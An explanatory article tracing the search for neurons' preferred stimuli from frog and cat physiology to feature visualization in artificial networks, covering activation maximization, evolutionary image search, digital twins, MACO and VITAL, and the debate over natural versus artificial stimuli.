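# Preferred stimuli of neurons and feature visualization in neural networks

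## What is a preferred stimulus?

The preferred stimulus of a neuron is the stimulus that makes it fire most. Physiologists have looked for preferred stimuli since at least the 1950s, mostly in the visual system, to find out what single cells do. Since 2009, researchers have run the same kind of search on artificial neural networks, which are computer programs made of many simple numerical elements whose connection strengths are learned from examples. The result is often a synthetic image, computed to activate one element as strongly as possible. Researchers in both fields then use the stimulus to infer what the cell or element is for, and most of the debate about the method is about this inference.

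Here, a *unit* is a neuron in a brain, or a neuron, channel or learned feature in an artificial network. Its *response* is how strongly it reacts to an input.

### What researchers measure

A neuron sends signals as brief electrical pulses of nearly constant size. An experimenter puts the tip of a fine electrode close to the cell or its fibre, shows the animal something and counts the pulses. The neuron's response is its firing rate, the number of pulses per second. This figure depends on the period it is averaged over and on whether the firing that occurs without the stimulus is subtracted. *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (Barlow, 1969) describes how cells in a cat's retina respond to a light lasting 1.28 seconds, averaging over the whole period and subtracting the background firing. Measured this way, the cells levelled off at about 100 pulses a second, although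 their peak rate was much higher. The same stimulus rarely produces exactly the same number of pulses twice, so experimenters repeat it and average the results.

In an artificial network, the response is the unit's *activation*, a number that the program computes. It is normally the same every time for a given input, and a researcher can read the activations of all units at once. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on networks that classify photographs, distinguishes a neuron at one position in a layer from a channel, which is the same pattern-matcher repeated at every position in the image. A researcher can measure either of these, or the network's score for a whole class, such as "dog", before the program converts its scores into probabilities.

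A unit in a visual system usually reacts to only part of the scene. The American physiologist Keffer Hartline introduced the term *receptive field* in the 1930s for the region of the retina where a change in brightness makes a given cell fire. In a neural network, a unit's receptive field is the patch of the image that its connections reach.

Now write r(x) for a unit's response to an input x, and X for the set of inputs that the experimenter is prepared to try. The *preferred stimulus* is

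x* = arg max r(x), over all x in X,

that is, whichever member of X gives the largest response. The unit's *tuning* is the whole function r: how the response varies across all inputs, including those that barely move it. An *invariance* is a change of the input that leaves r the same, and *selectivity* is how much more the unit responds to some inputs than to others. The set X is part of the definition. A physiologist who shows only spots of light will find the best spot.

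### From the frog's eye to the neuron doctrine

That limitation concerned Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*. Earlier experiments on the frog had used small spots of light, and the team suspected that the laws found this way could be true but misleading, because spots would reveal little about the retina if it picks out particular patterns. So they recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve and showed the frog as wide a range of things as they could, including things it would eat and things it would flee. The eye faced the inside of a grey aluminium hemisphere, 14 inches across, and the experimenters slid objects over the inner surface with a magnet on the outside.

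They sorted the fibres into four types, which responded to sustained contrast, to the convexity of a dark object's outline, to moving edges and to dimming. They found the convexity fibres the most remarkable. A convexity fibre with a receptive field about 7° wide did not respond when an 8° dark square crossed the field with an edge leading, but responded well when the same square crossed with a corner leading. The response grew as the object became smaller and more sharply curved, until the object was about half as wide as the receptive field. Below about 1°, the response to movement across the field fell. This rise and fall is part of the fibre's tuning, and the peak marks its preferred size. Changes in lighting had little effect on the response, which is an example of invariance.

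In one demonstration, Lettvin and colleagues waved a large colour photograph of grass and flowers, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the eye. The fibre did not respond. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. They admitted they had been tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

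They looked for the stimulus that caused the most activity in a fibre, and then for the aspect of that stimulus that excited the fibre, such that varying anything else had little effect. They took each fibre to measure how much a stimulus has of the quality that excites it most, and they named the fibre after that quality. They used the maximum in place of the full tuning function because, they argued, a moving pattern has too many independent variables for anyone to measure that function. Even isolating the effect of curvature would require trying every configuration of three spots, moving in a large variety of ways. They claimed this interpretation only for the frog.

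Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, proposed comparing the patterns of light that work best at successive stages between the retina and the cortex. They hoped to learn what each stage contributes to perception. According to the history *The life of the cortical column*, their cortical cells at first did not respond to the light and dark spots they had adopted from earlier work on the retina. Then in 1958, after several hours on one cell, they slid a black dot into the instrument that projected the stimuli, and the cell "went off like a machine gun". The edge of the glass slide had cast a faint moving line across the retina, and the cell responded to lines at that angle, not to the dot. If they had used only spots, they might have reported that the cell had no visual response.

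Hubel and Wiesel also suggested how such a cell could arise, and Barlow summarised the scheme in logical terms. A cell that sums the output of a well-chosen set of earlier cells will fire vigorously only when all parts of a bar are present, which is roughly an "and". A later cell that combines many bar cells with the same angle but different positions will respond to the bar wherever it falls, which is an "or". Repeating the two operations enough times might produce cells that respond to quite complex patterns despite irrelevant changes.

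The British physiologist Horace Barlow, who had worked on the frog's retina himself, at first doubted much of what Lettvin's group reported, but by 1969 he was convinced. He called the pattern that a cell responds to its *trigger feature*. Suppose that this feature is a brightening, and let p be the probability that the receptors would absorb the light they did if no brightening had occurred. Barlow proposed that the cell's firing follows something like −log p, so that a strong response means the feature is almost certainly present. His recordings from the cat resembled the calculated curves in some respects but not in others (the real cells levelled off), and he called the choice of function arbitrary. On this view, a weak response is weak evidence for the same feature, and the maximum response matters because it is the cell's strongest evidence.

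In 1972 Barlow turned this into a general programme in *Single Units and Sensation: A Neuron Doctrine for Perceptual Psychology?* The article begins with five "dogmas". The first, as quoted in Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*, is that understanding nervous function requires looking at interactions between cells, rather than at anything larger or smaller. According to the doctrine, a cell detects its trigger feature, and a percept is the activity of a small number of such cells. David Marr, a theorist of vision, later objected that this leaves out the level of computation, meaning what problem the cells solve and why.

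### The grandmother cell

In its extreme form, the doctrine assigns a separate cell, or a set of interchangeable cells, to each thing a person can recognise. Neuroscientists call such a cell a *grandmother cell*, a neuron that responds only to one complex and meaningful thing, such as one's grandmother. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the name to a joke that Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In the joke, a neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether in the flesh, in caricature or upside down. The surgeon removes them from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel. Portnoy can then remember the blintzes he used to eat but not who cooked them, and the surgeon moves on to grandmother cells.

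Unknown to Lettvin, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same idea in 1967. He expected to find what he called "gnostic" neurons for faces, hands, emotional expressions and places, with each category in its own area of cortex, so that damage to one area would abolish recognition of one category. In 1969 and 1972, Gross and his colleagues reported similar neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a region now known to be near the top of the visual hierarchy. These neurons fired selectively to hands and to faces, and Konorski saw his idea confirmed.

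Gross points out that, strictly defined, a grandmother cell must respond to only one face, whatever its size, orientation or colour. Most face cells fail this test. Even the most selective usually fire to a variety of other faces, though more weakly. Different cells also respond to different aspects of a face, which suggests that the pattern across a group of them identifies the individual. Barlow did not believe in grandmother cells either. He thought one cell could not carry all the dimensions of a percept, so he proposed small groups of "cardinal" cells. The name was a joking reference to William James's "pontifical" cell, since cardinals rank below popes and are more numerous. Konorski was the idea's one serious early advocate. Textbooks have since used it largely as a straw man to contrast with the theory that many cells jointly represent a thing.

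Researchers still look for such units. In *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, Knauer and Rodner (2026) examined TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. They fed it hospital emergency records and treated diagnostic codes as the concepts. Their selectivity index, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures one diagnosis's share of a unit's associations with all the diagnoses on the list, so a grandmother cell would score close to 1. Most units were not selective for any diagnosis. The highest score was 0.73, and the index tends to be higher when the list of concepts is short. They concluded that they had found no grandmother cell.

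### Activation maximization

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, credit Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) with carrying the search for preferred stimuli into artificial networks as an explicit optimization problem. In their notation the problem is

x* = arg max a(θ, x),

where x is an image, a is the activation of the chosen unit and θ stands for the network's connection strengths. Training a network means adjusting θ to suit a collection of images. *Activation maximization* turns this round: θ stays fixed, and the program adjusts the image, pixel by pixel, in whatever direction raises the activation. The starting point can be random noise. When the purpose is to let people see what a unit responds to, the usual name is *feature visualization*.

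Hubel and Wiesel could only find the right stimulus by chance. Someone with full access to a network can calculate which change to an image will raise a unit's response, so the search is no longer limited to existing pictures. Nguyen and colleagues note that searches from different random starting points often arrive at similar images, which can suggest that the unit has a single preferred stimulus.

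The survey presents feature visualization as a continuation of physiology. It opens with Hubel and Wiesel's experiment on a cat, and calls the cell that responded to oriented edges by its customary name, an "edge detector", which already implies that the cell's function is to detect edges.

### From largest response to representation

Written out, the reasoning that physiologists and network researchers share goes as follows.

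1. This input gives the unit's largest response.
2. So the unit detects what the input shows.
3. So the system uses the unit to represent that thing.

The claim that an input gives the largest response assumes that the search covered the inputs that matter. Spots of light, for example, were the wrong set for the cat's cortex. Even with the right set, the search may end at a local maximum, because activation maximization is a non-convex problem, as Nguyen and colleagues note. Responses in a brain are also noisy, so the stimulus with the largest response among thousands probably owes part of its lead to chance, which the experimenter can check by showing it again.

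A preferred stimulus does not by itself show what a unit detects, because an input contains many things at once. If a picture of a bird on a branch activates a unit, the unit may be responding to the bird or to the branch. The grass-and-flowers test addressed this kind of question well, and it supports a description like "small dark object that moves against its background". Calling the object a "bug" also draws on what we know of the frog's diet. Naming what a unit detects also assumes something about its responses to other inputs. A fly detector must not respond to things that are not flies, and Barlow thought this was the harder half of pattern recognition, since so many stimuli share some features with the right one. The preferred stimulus gives no information about whether a unit meets this requirement. It also would not reveal that a unit responds almost as strongly to something unrelated,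 or that it signals by dropping below its resting rate. *Feature Visualization* already questioned whether single neurons are always the right things to interpret.

The claim about representation assumes that other cells, or later layers, use the unit's response, and that the behaviour of the animal or program depends on it. Some circumstantial evidence supports this for the frog. A frog will starve among motionless food but leap at any small thing that moves like an insect, which fits the convexity fibres well. Lettvin and colleagues also found that the four types of fibre end in four separate layers of the tectum, the part of the frog's brain that receives the optic nerve, so the signal at least reaches the brain. But to show that the frog uses these fibres to catch flies, someone would have to silence only them and see whether it still snaps at a fly. Lettvin's invented surgeon did the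 equivalent when he removed the mother cells and then questioned his patient.

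## How is a preferred stimulus found or synthesized?

The goal of every search for a preferred stimulus is to find the input x* that produces the largest response r(x) within a set X of allowed inputs. Searches differ in what X contains and in how they move through it, and both affect the resulting image.

### The linear case

Suppose an image has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a unit multiplies them by the weights w = (3, 4) and adds the results:

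r(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂.

If X has no limits, there is no preferred stimulus, because doubling the image doubles the response. So let X contain only inputs of length at most 1, meaning x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1, where length is a rough measure of contrast. The response equals the length of w times the length of x times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is largest when x has length 1 and points the same way as w. Since w has length 5, x* = (3/5, 4/5) = (0.6, 0.8), and the response is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The preferred stimulus is a scaled-down picture of the weights. Together with the response of 5, it is enough to recover w and predict the response to every other input.

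Even for this unit, the best input depends on X. If each pixel is limited separately to values between −1 and 1, the best input is (1, 1), with a response of 7, and the picture no longer shows that the weights differ. If X is a collection of three "photographs", (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), the best input is (0.8, 0.6), with a response of 4.8. This response is close to the true maximum, but the picture wrongly suggests that the first pixel has the larger weight.

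For nonlinear units, the optimum is no longer a picture of the weights. Take r(x) = max(3x₁, 4x₂), a two-pixel version of the "or" in Hubel and Wiesel's scheme. Among inputs of length at most 1, (0, 1) produces the strongest response, 4. This optimum doesn't show that the first pixel can also drive the unit. A search that starts near the lower peak at (1, 0), where the response is 3, and accepts only improvements will end there. In the mouse preprint *Inception in visual cortex*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues note that much of what we know about sensory processing rests on nearly linear models and their optimal stimuli, although even the brain's primary sensory areas are nonlinear.

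### Ranking natural images

The simplest approach is to present many existing images, record the response to each and rank the images by response. It requires only a set of images and a way to measure responses, so it works for both neurons and network units. The ranking also includes images that produce a moderate response or hardly any. *Feature Visualization* describes this as a big advantage over optimization, which usually yields one extreme example.

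The top-ranked stimulus can evoke a response well below the unit's maximum. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, measured this shortfall in CaffeNet, an image-classifying network whose units stood in for neurons. They drew random samples from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and compared the best response in each sample with the best among all 1,431,167 photographs. The best response grew roughly with the logarithm of the sample size, so each tenfold increase in the number of images added about the same amount. For units in the late layers, samples from just ten categories did worse than samples from the whole collection. Physiologists often work with a few categories and so may miss stronger stimuli, although Xiao and Kreiman grant that good intuitions about a neuron can make up for some of the loss.

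For example, the highest activation of the "goldfish" output unit was 30.67 among 10,000 random photographs and 40.55 among all of ImageNet. Both photographs showed goldfish.

A collection of photographs also contains things that usually appear together, such as fish and water. Ranking the photographs can't show which of the two raises the response unless some of them show only one. An optimized image contains only what raised the response, and *Feature Visualization* gives this as the main reason to synthesize images.

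### Evolving images on a live neuron

An experimenter who records from a neuron can't see the connections that produce its response, and so can't calculate how to change an image to strengthen that response. The experimenter can still use trial and error, as long as the trials aren't arbitrary. XDream combines three parts in a loop: a *generator* (a network that turns a list of numbers, called a *code*, into an image), the neuron, and an algorithm that proposes new codes.

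1. The program draws a set of random codes, and the generator turns each into an image.
2. The experimenter shows the images and gives each a score, such as the number of pulses it evoked.
3. A genetic algorithm keeps the codes with high scores, mixes them and alters them slightly to make the next set.
4. The loop repeats until the scores stop rising.

Xiao and Kreiman tested this on network units, where they could check the result against all of ImageNet. Each search ran for 500 generations of 20 images, a total of 10,000 presentations, which they consider feasible in an ordinary experiment. For the goldfish unit, activation levelled off after about 300 generations, and the final image produced an activation of 72.42, almost 1.8 times that of the best photograph. Across six network architectures, evolved images typically produced higher activation than any photograph in ImageNet, except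 in the early layers of two networks.

They also repeated searches from ten different random starts. The final activations varied little (the standard deviation of the change was under 10%), but the images differed pixel by pixel. When they blended the codes of two of these images, the halfway image still activated the unit much more than most photographs did, but for units in the late layers it was less effective than either original. Each run therefore finds only one of the good images, which may lie on separate peaks of activation or along a curved ridge that a straight line between two of them would leave.

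In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) ran the loop in living macaque monkeys, with electrodes implanted in three visual areas. Each day they chose one site that responded to images, often a small cluster of cells rather than a single neuron, and found its receptive field so that they could place the images there. While the monkey held its gaze on a small target, each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, followed by a 150-millisecond gap. An image's score was the mean firing rate between 50 and 200 milliseconds after it appeared. Each search started from 30 images and ran for 10 to 60 rounds, until the response stopped rising. The team also showed the same ten reference images throughout, to distinguish real improvement from drift in the recording.

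They used an evolution strategy called CMA-ES instead of a genetic algorithm. It samples codes from a distribution centred on its current best guess, then shifts the distribution towards the codes that scored well and stretches it in the directions that improved scores. Each image appeared only once, so individual scores were noisy and progress depended on trends across the whole round.

At four images a second, 10,000 presentations take about 42 minutes of display time, while showing all of ImageNet once would take about 99 hours. However, each session serves only one site, and the search doesn't always succeed. With the more flexible of the two generators that Wang and Ponce tried, about a quarter of their searches failed to raise the firing rate reliably. The search is also limited to images that the generator can produce.

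### Gradient ascent on a digital twin

The *gradient* of r at an image x is a list with one number per pixel, giving how fast the response would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Gradient ascent adds a small multiple of this list to the image, over and over:

x ← x + η∇r(x),

where ∇r(x) is the gradient and η is the step size. For the two-pixel linear unit, the gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. Starting from (0, 0) with η = 0.1, the first step gives (0.3, 0.4), with a response of 2.5, and the second gives (0.6, 0.8), with a response of 5. A third step would leave the allowed set, so the program would shrink the image back to length 1, which returns it to (0.6, 0.8). For a nonlinear unit the gradient changes with the image, and the program has to calculate it again at every step.

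Researchers can't directly compute the gradient of a real neuron's response to an image, but they can compute it for a network trained to predict that response. Walker, Cobos and colleagues (2019) used such a network, called a *digital twin*, in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*. They recorded from thousands of neurons in mice and trained the network to predict the responses. It had three convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small filters at every position) shared by all the neurons, followed by a separate linear stage for each neuron. Because the shared layers learn from all the recordings at once, the part fitted to each neuron can be comparatively simple. The team then used gradient ascent on the twin to find each neuron's "most exciting image". When they showed these images to the mice, the same neurons responded strongly.

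Using the twin moves nearly all of the search out of the animal. One set of recordings serves thousands of neurons, and the twin can also rank a million photographs, or find the image that lowers the response most, without further recording. But the team has to find the same cells again to test the images. The search also maximizes the twin's predicted response rather than the neuron's actual response. It moves away from the images the twin was trained on, towards images where nobody has checked its predictions, and it tends to pick images whose response the twin overestimates. The results therefore have to be tested in the animal, although this checks only the images the search produced, not those it missed.

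### Gradient ascent on a network unit

A unit in an artificial network doesn't need a twin, because the program can run the image forward through the network itself, then work backwards through the layers to get the gradient for each pixel. This is impossible if the program can only query the network, but evolutionary search methods such as XDream still work because they use only the unit's responses.

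The researcher has to decide what to maximize. If the target is a channel, the program adds up the activations at all positions, so it can raise the total by filling the picture with copies of a pattern. *Feature Visualization* used channels for most of its images.

For an output class, the choice is between the raw score and the probability. With two classes whose scores are a and b, the probability of the first is

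p = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ),

which depends only on a − b. Lowering b by 1 raises p exactly as much as raising a by 1. An image with a high probability of "dog" might therefore owe it to the absence of anything like a cat. *Feature Visualization* reports better images from raw scores, but it also mentions another possible reason, which is that probabilities may just be harder to optimize.

Because ascent from one starting point finds only one peak, *Feature Visualization* optimizes several images together and adds a *diversity term* to the objective, which penalizes the images for being alike. Images count as alike to the extent that the same pairs of channels are active together in each, a measure taken from work on imitating artistic styles. For one unit in the network GoogLeNet, optimizing a single image produced eyes and downward-curving edges that looked like the top of a dog's head. With the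 diversity term, some of the images had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, but they all had the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed the importance of this texture, and they included one of a spoon with roughly the same colour and texture. The diversity term can also introduce irrelevant details, because it pushes the images to differ.

The four procedures compare as follows.

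| Procedure | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking natural images | A large collection and measured responses | Anything outside the collection; which of two things that occur together matters |
| Evolution on a live neuron | A generator and a recording session for each site | Images the generator can't draw; other peaks; small gains hidden by noise |
| Ascent on a digital twin | Recordings to train the twin, and a second session with the same neurons | Whatever the twin predicts wrongly; other peaks |
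| Ascent on a network unit | Full access to the network's connection strengths | Other peaks; images that resemble real inputs |

### Why unconstrained ascent produces noise

The last entry in the table is the main practical difficulty. When the program can set every pixel freely, it usually produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns, yet the unit responds to it very strongly. If the ascent runs long enough, some of what the unit detects in photographs also tends to appear, but the patterns dominate.

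Part of the explanation is the number of pixels. Suppose a unit adds up 10,000 pixels with weights of +0.1 or −0.1 in no visible order. Changing each pixel by 0.01, up or down to match the sign of its weight, raises the response by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10. The change looks like faint static. A recognizable object has to be smooth in some places and sharp in others, so it raises the response much less for the same amount of contrast. *Feature Visualization* relates these patterns to *adversarial examples*, which are images altered, often invisibly, to make a network misclassify them.

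The networks' architecture also adds a regular pattern to the image. Many layers skip positions to save computation. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each fall under two placements, but pixel 4 falls under only one. Pixels that feed more outputs tend to get larger gradients, so in two dimensions each step of the ascent adds a faint checkerboard to the image. *Feature Visualization* describes this effect as an important part of the cause but says that nobody fully understands the patterns.

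These images are consistent with the definition of x*, since the preferred stimulus may well be a noisy image if X contains every possible image. But they are a poor guide to how the unit responds to photographs, so researchers who want to study that have to make X smaller.

### Simple constraints

Most constraints take one of two forms. A hard limit removes images from X, as the limit on length did. A penalty leaves them in but charges for them:

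x* = arg max [r(x) − λR(x)],

where R(x) measures how unnatural the image is and λ sets the price. For the two-pixel linear unit, with R(x) = x₁² + x₂² and λ = 2.5, this again gives (0.6, 0.8). A higher price gives a fainter picture.

Limiting an image's vector length or contrast helps make comparisons fair, since otherwise one image might produce a stronger response just by being brighter. But these limits do little to prevent noise, because noise produces strong responses even at low contrast.

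Frequency penalties target the noise directly. The *frequency* of detail in an image is how fine it is, from broad shading (low) to fine texture (high). The program can penalize differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image slightly after every step. Sharp edges also consist of high frequencies, so they fade along with the noise. For a unit that responds to fine stripes, the program could therefore produce a picture of something else. Some researchers replaced the blur with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges, which helps somewhat.

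Another constraint is to move, rotate or rescale the image by a small random amount before each step. This selects the image with the highest average response over these changes. Moving the image by one pixel greatly weakens the response to a checkerboard that depends on exact alignment with the network's filters, but not the response to a picture of a dog. The constraint therefore favours images that tolerate small movements, even for units that are sensitive to such movements.

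*Feature Visualization* combined random shifts with a change of coordinates. The program adjusted the strengths of the waves that make up the image instead of its pixels, and rescaled them so that every frequency carries equal energy in ordinary photographs. It treated colours similarly. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so equal steps in the new coordinates change coarse structure more than fine detail. In principle, this leaves every peak where it was and alters only the route of the ascent, including which peak it reaches. When researchers stop after a fixed number of steps, the image also depends partly on the route. It is unclear whether the new coordinates also act as a constraint. The images kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests that the ascent had not yet reached a peak. But with all other constraints off, the new coordinates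 alone seemed to reduce the noise. The full recipe ran for 2,560 steps, and at each one the program padded the image, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

### Generator networks

Blurring and random shifts came into use around 2015, and generator networks followed in 2016. With a generator G, the program searches over codes z instead of pixels:

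z* = arg max r(G(z)), and x* = G(z*).

X is then the set of images that the generator G can produce. This constraint gives more realistic images than any other, but it makes it hard to tell which parts of an image come from the unit and which from the generator, and this can create false impressions.

Wang and Ponce compared two image generators. The first, DeePSim, learned to reconstruct photographs from the activations they caused in a layer of CaffeNet. According to *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, this training makes DeePSim more expressive than an ordinary image generator, because codes that were not in its training data can produce mixtures of contours, spots, colours and textures that resemble no particular object. The second, BigGAN, learned to produce realistic photographs centred on one object. Its images were closer to ImageNet photographs, scoring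 about 10 on a standard measure of distance, compared with about 197 for DeePSim's. But DeePSim reproduced randomly chosen photographs much more faithfully, while BigGAN tended to produce an object regardless of what the photograph showed.

They then ran both searches at once on the same site in a monkey's brain, alternating the images. In one session, the DeePSim search ended with a brown curved surface and the BigGAN search with a bird-like creature on grass. The two sets of images evoked about the same firing rate. An experimenter using only BigGAN might have recorded the site's preferred stimulus as a bird, although nothing in the DeePSim result suggested one.

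### Fixed Fourier magnitudes: MACO

The recipe from *Feature Visualization* worked well on the networks of its time, but less well on later, deeper ones. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, applied it to a vision transformer, a newer type of network, and averaged the frequency spectra of the synthesized images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The images had far more energy at high frequencies than photographs do, which did not happen with older networks such as VGG. Adding more random transformations didn't solve the problem.

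Their method, MACO, uses the fact that any image is a sum of waves, each with a *magnitude* (how strong it is) and a *phase* (where its crests fall). People recognize objects mainly by phase. So the program averages the magnitudes over a large set of photographs, once, and then holds them fixed at that average, m. Only the phases φ change:

φ* = arg max E[r(τ(F⁻¹(m·e^(iφ))))].

Here F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image, τ is a random transformation, and E is the average over such transformations. The ascent can't build up energy at high frequencies, because the amount at each frequency is fixed. The method has no λ to tune and half as many numbers to adjust. Two transformations are enough, adding a little random noise and cropping to a random region that covers about a quarter of the image on average. During the ascent, the program also records which regions had the largest gradients, then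 makes the rest of the final image transparent.

Fel and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see what each contributed. In a vision transformer called FlexiViT, the full method gave an average class score of 5.1. The score rose to 8.2 without the transparency and the cropping, and to 11.7 without the noise as well. Removing the cropping and the noise also moved the images further from real photographs on both measures used. The older Fourier method showed the same trade-off, scoring 3.2 with its transformations and 12.4 without them. The legible images therefore activate the unit most only within a smaller set of images.

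Holding the magnitudes fixed also excludes some simple images. A plain grating of stripes has nearly all its energy at a few frequencies, so it isn't in the set, and the method will produce a different image for a unit that responds best to gratings. Fel and colleagues acknowledge more generally that a visualization may have to depart from the frequencies of natural images to show that a network relies on something odd.

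### Matching natural activations: VITAL

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) objected that existing methods, including MACO, still filled images with repeated patterns and irrelevant details. They replaced maximization with a search for an image whose activations in earlier layers are distributed like those of real images to which the unit responds.

The method starts with a set of reference images. For an output class, these are random photographs of the class. For a unit inside the network, the method ranks patches of natural photographs by how strongly they activate the unit and takes the top ones, each from a different photograph. The program then sorts each channel's activations in the synthesized image and in the references, and matches smallest with smallest and largest with largest. For example, if a channel has activations (2, 9, 4) at three positions in the synthesized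 image and (1, 3, 5) in the reference, the target for those positions is (1, 5, 3). The mean squared difference is (1 + 16 + 1)/3 = 6, and most of it comes from the 9. Gradient descent changes the image to reduce this difference, summed over channels and a few layers. An image covered in copies of one pattern would have too many high activations in some channels, which would increase the difference.

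Matching alone would also copy whatever tends to surround the object. If most of the references for a bird's beak include grass, their activations include responses to grass. Görgün and colleagues therefore weight each activation by its *relevance*, an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit's response. They compute this estimate by tracing the response backwards through the network. They also add mild penalties on contrast and on differences between neighbouring pixels. Generating an image for a class takes about 40 seconds, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO, and generating one for an internal unit takes two to three minutes.

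In their examples, the classes are much easier to recognize than with the older methods, and they also tested this with human participants. They concede that every method they tried, including their own, has trouble with complex spatial arrangements. VITAL may have this trouble because sorting discards the positions of the activations. The images also depend on the references, so if the collection lacks a kind of input that activates the unit, the picture will probably lack it too. Because the program isn't designed to raise r(x), its result is not a preferred stimulus in the sense used here. It is closer to a typical example of the inputs that already ranked highest, and a quite different image might activate the unit more strongly.

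## Should neurons be probed with natural or artificial stimuli?

Researchers searching for a neuron's preferred stimulus must first choose which stimuli to try. Sensory neuroscientists have long argued over whether these should be natural (photographs and films of the world) or artificial (spots, bars, gratings and random noise). *Nature Neuroscience* published both positions in its December 2005 issue. Felsen and Dan (2005), in *A natural approach to studying vision*, argued that natural stimuli are vital for understanding sensory processing. Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, replied that using natural stimuli as the main probe is too difficult to be useful.

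Both camps want models that can predict a neuron's response to any stimulus, whether or not that stimulus occurs in nature. *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005), a joint review by researchers from both sides, including Yang Dan and Nicole Rust, uses this as the standard for understanding the visual system. The camps disagree about which stimuli will lead to such models. Most of the dispute concerns the primary visual cortex, or V1, which is the first area of cortex to process signals from the eyes and where Hubel and Wiesel found cells that respond to lines.

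### When the choice makes no difference

An experimenter who doesn't know the weights of the earlier two-pixel linear unit, (3, 4), can find them with several kinds of stimuli. Two spots of light, (1, 0) and (0, 1), evoke responses of 3 and 4, which are the weights. Two striped patterns, (1, 1) and (1, −1), evoke 7 and −1. Half the sum of these responses is 3 and half the difference is 4, so the stripes give the same weights. Two photographs would also work, provided that neither is a scaled copy of the other. In general, the experimenter needs n stimuli, none of which is a weighted sum of the others, to find the weights of a linear unit with n input pixels and predict its response to any image.

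Real neurons are only approximately linear, and only for weak stimuli, so some complete sets of stimuli work better than others. *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli* (Victor, 2026) compares spots with gratings. A tiny spot has to be very bright to raise the response above the noise, and a sudden bright flash is about the worst stimulus for keeping a neuron in its linear range. A grating spreads its contrast over a large area and can change smoothly. A grating also exposes nonlinearity directly. If its brightness oscillates four times a second, a linear neuron's response will too, so any part of the response at eight or twelve cycles a second shows that the neuron isn't linear.

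Neither set is enough for a strongly nonlinear unit. Suppose a unit's response is r = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), so it needs light on both pixels. A spot of intensity 1 on either pixel alone evokes no response, but two such spots together evoke a response of 0.5. The experimenter would have to try combinations, and there are too many to try them all. Olshausen points out in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?* that even a patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 grey levels allows 2³⁸⁴ images, more than 10¹⁰⁰.

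Random noise samples all combinations without favouring any. It has worked well in the retina and for V1 neurons with broad tuning and fairly simple nonlinearities, but it misses much of what neurons select for in V4, an area further up the visual hierarchy, and in the areas beyond. Victor explains that any particular image is so rare in the noise that in practice it never appears. If a neuron responded only to one black-and-white pattern of 8 by 8 pixels, and random patterns were shown at 30 per second, the right one would take nearly 20 billion years to appear on average. Real neurons tolerate some deviation from their best pattern, but probably not enough to make the wait practical for neurons that respond to complex shapes. Natural images are more likely to fall in the small region of stimulus space where such a neuron responds at all.

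### The case for artificial stimuli

Rust and Movshon's main evidence is the history of research on V1. By about 1985, physiologists had a standard model of its cells. In this model, a *simple cell* compares the image with one filter, a template of light and dark regions that may change over time, and fires when the match exceeds a threshold. A *complex cell*, which tolerates shifts in position, squares the outputs of two such filters and adds them. The model explains responses to bars, edges and gratings, and gives a credible account of responses to checkerboards, random dots and photographs.

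It also fails in several known ways. Many cells need more filters than the model allows. Three mechanisms adjust a cell's sensitivity to the average brightness, the contrast and the timing of the stimulus, and earlier contrast also affects the response. Stimuli outside the receptive field can suppress the cell, and the pulses have a finer temporal structure than the model's random firing produces. Researchers discovered all these effects with bars, gratings and similar stimuli rather than natural images. Rust and Movshon combine the effects into a "new standard model".

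Artificial stimuli give experimenters a lot of control. To find out whether one grating suppresses the response to another, an experimenter can show the first alone, the second alone and then both. A photograph contains many patterns at once, in combinations that the experimenter didn't choose and whose statistics nobody fully understands. Turner, Sanchez Giraldo and colleagues also list strong correlations across space and time as one reason that responses to natural inputs are hard to understand.

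These correlations can make a unit seem to respond to pixels that don't affect it. Suppose a unit responds only to the first of two neighbouring pixels, r = x₁, and that in photographs each pixel has a variance of 1 and the two have a correlation of 0.8. The simplest way to estimate the unit's receptive field is to weight each photograph by the response it evoked and then average the weighted photographs. This gives (1, 0.8), although the second pixel's true weight is 0. An analyst who knows that the unit is linear can measure the correlation in the photographs and correct for it.

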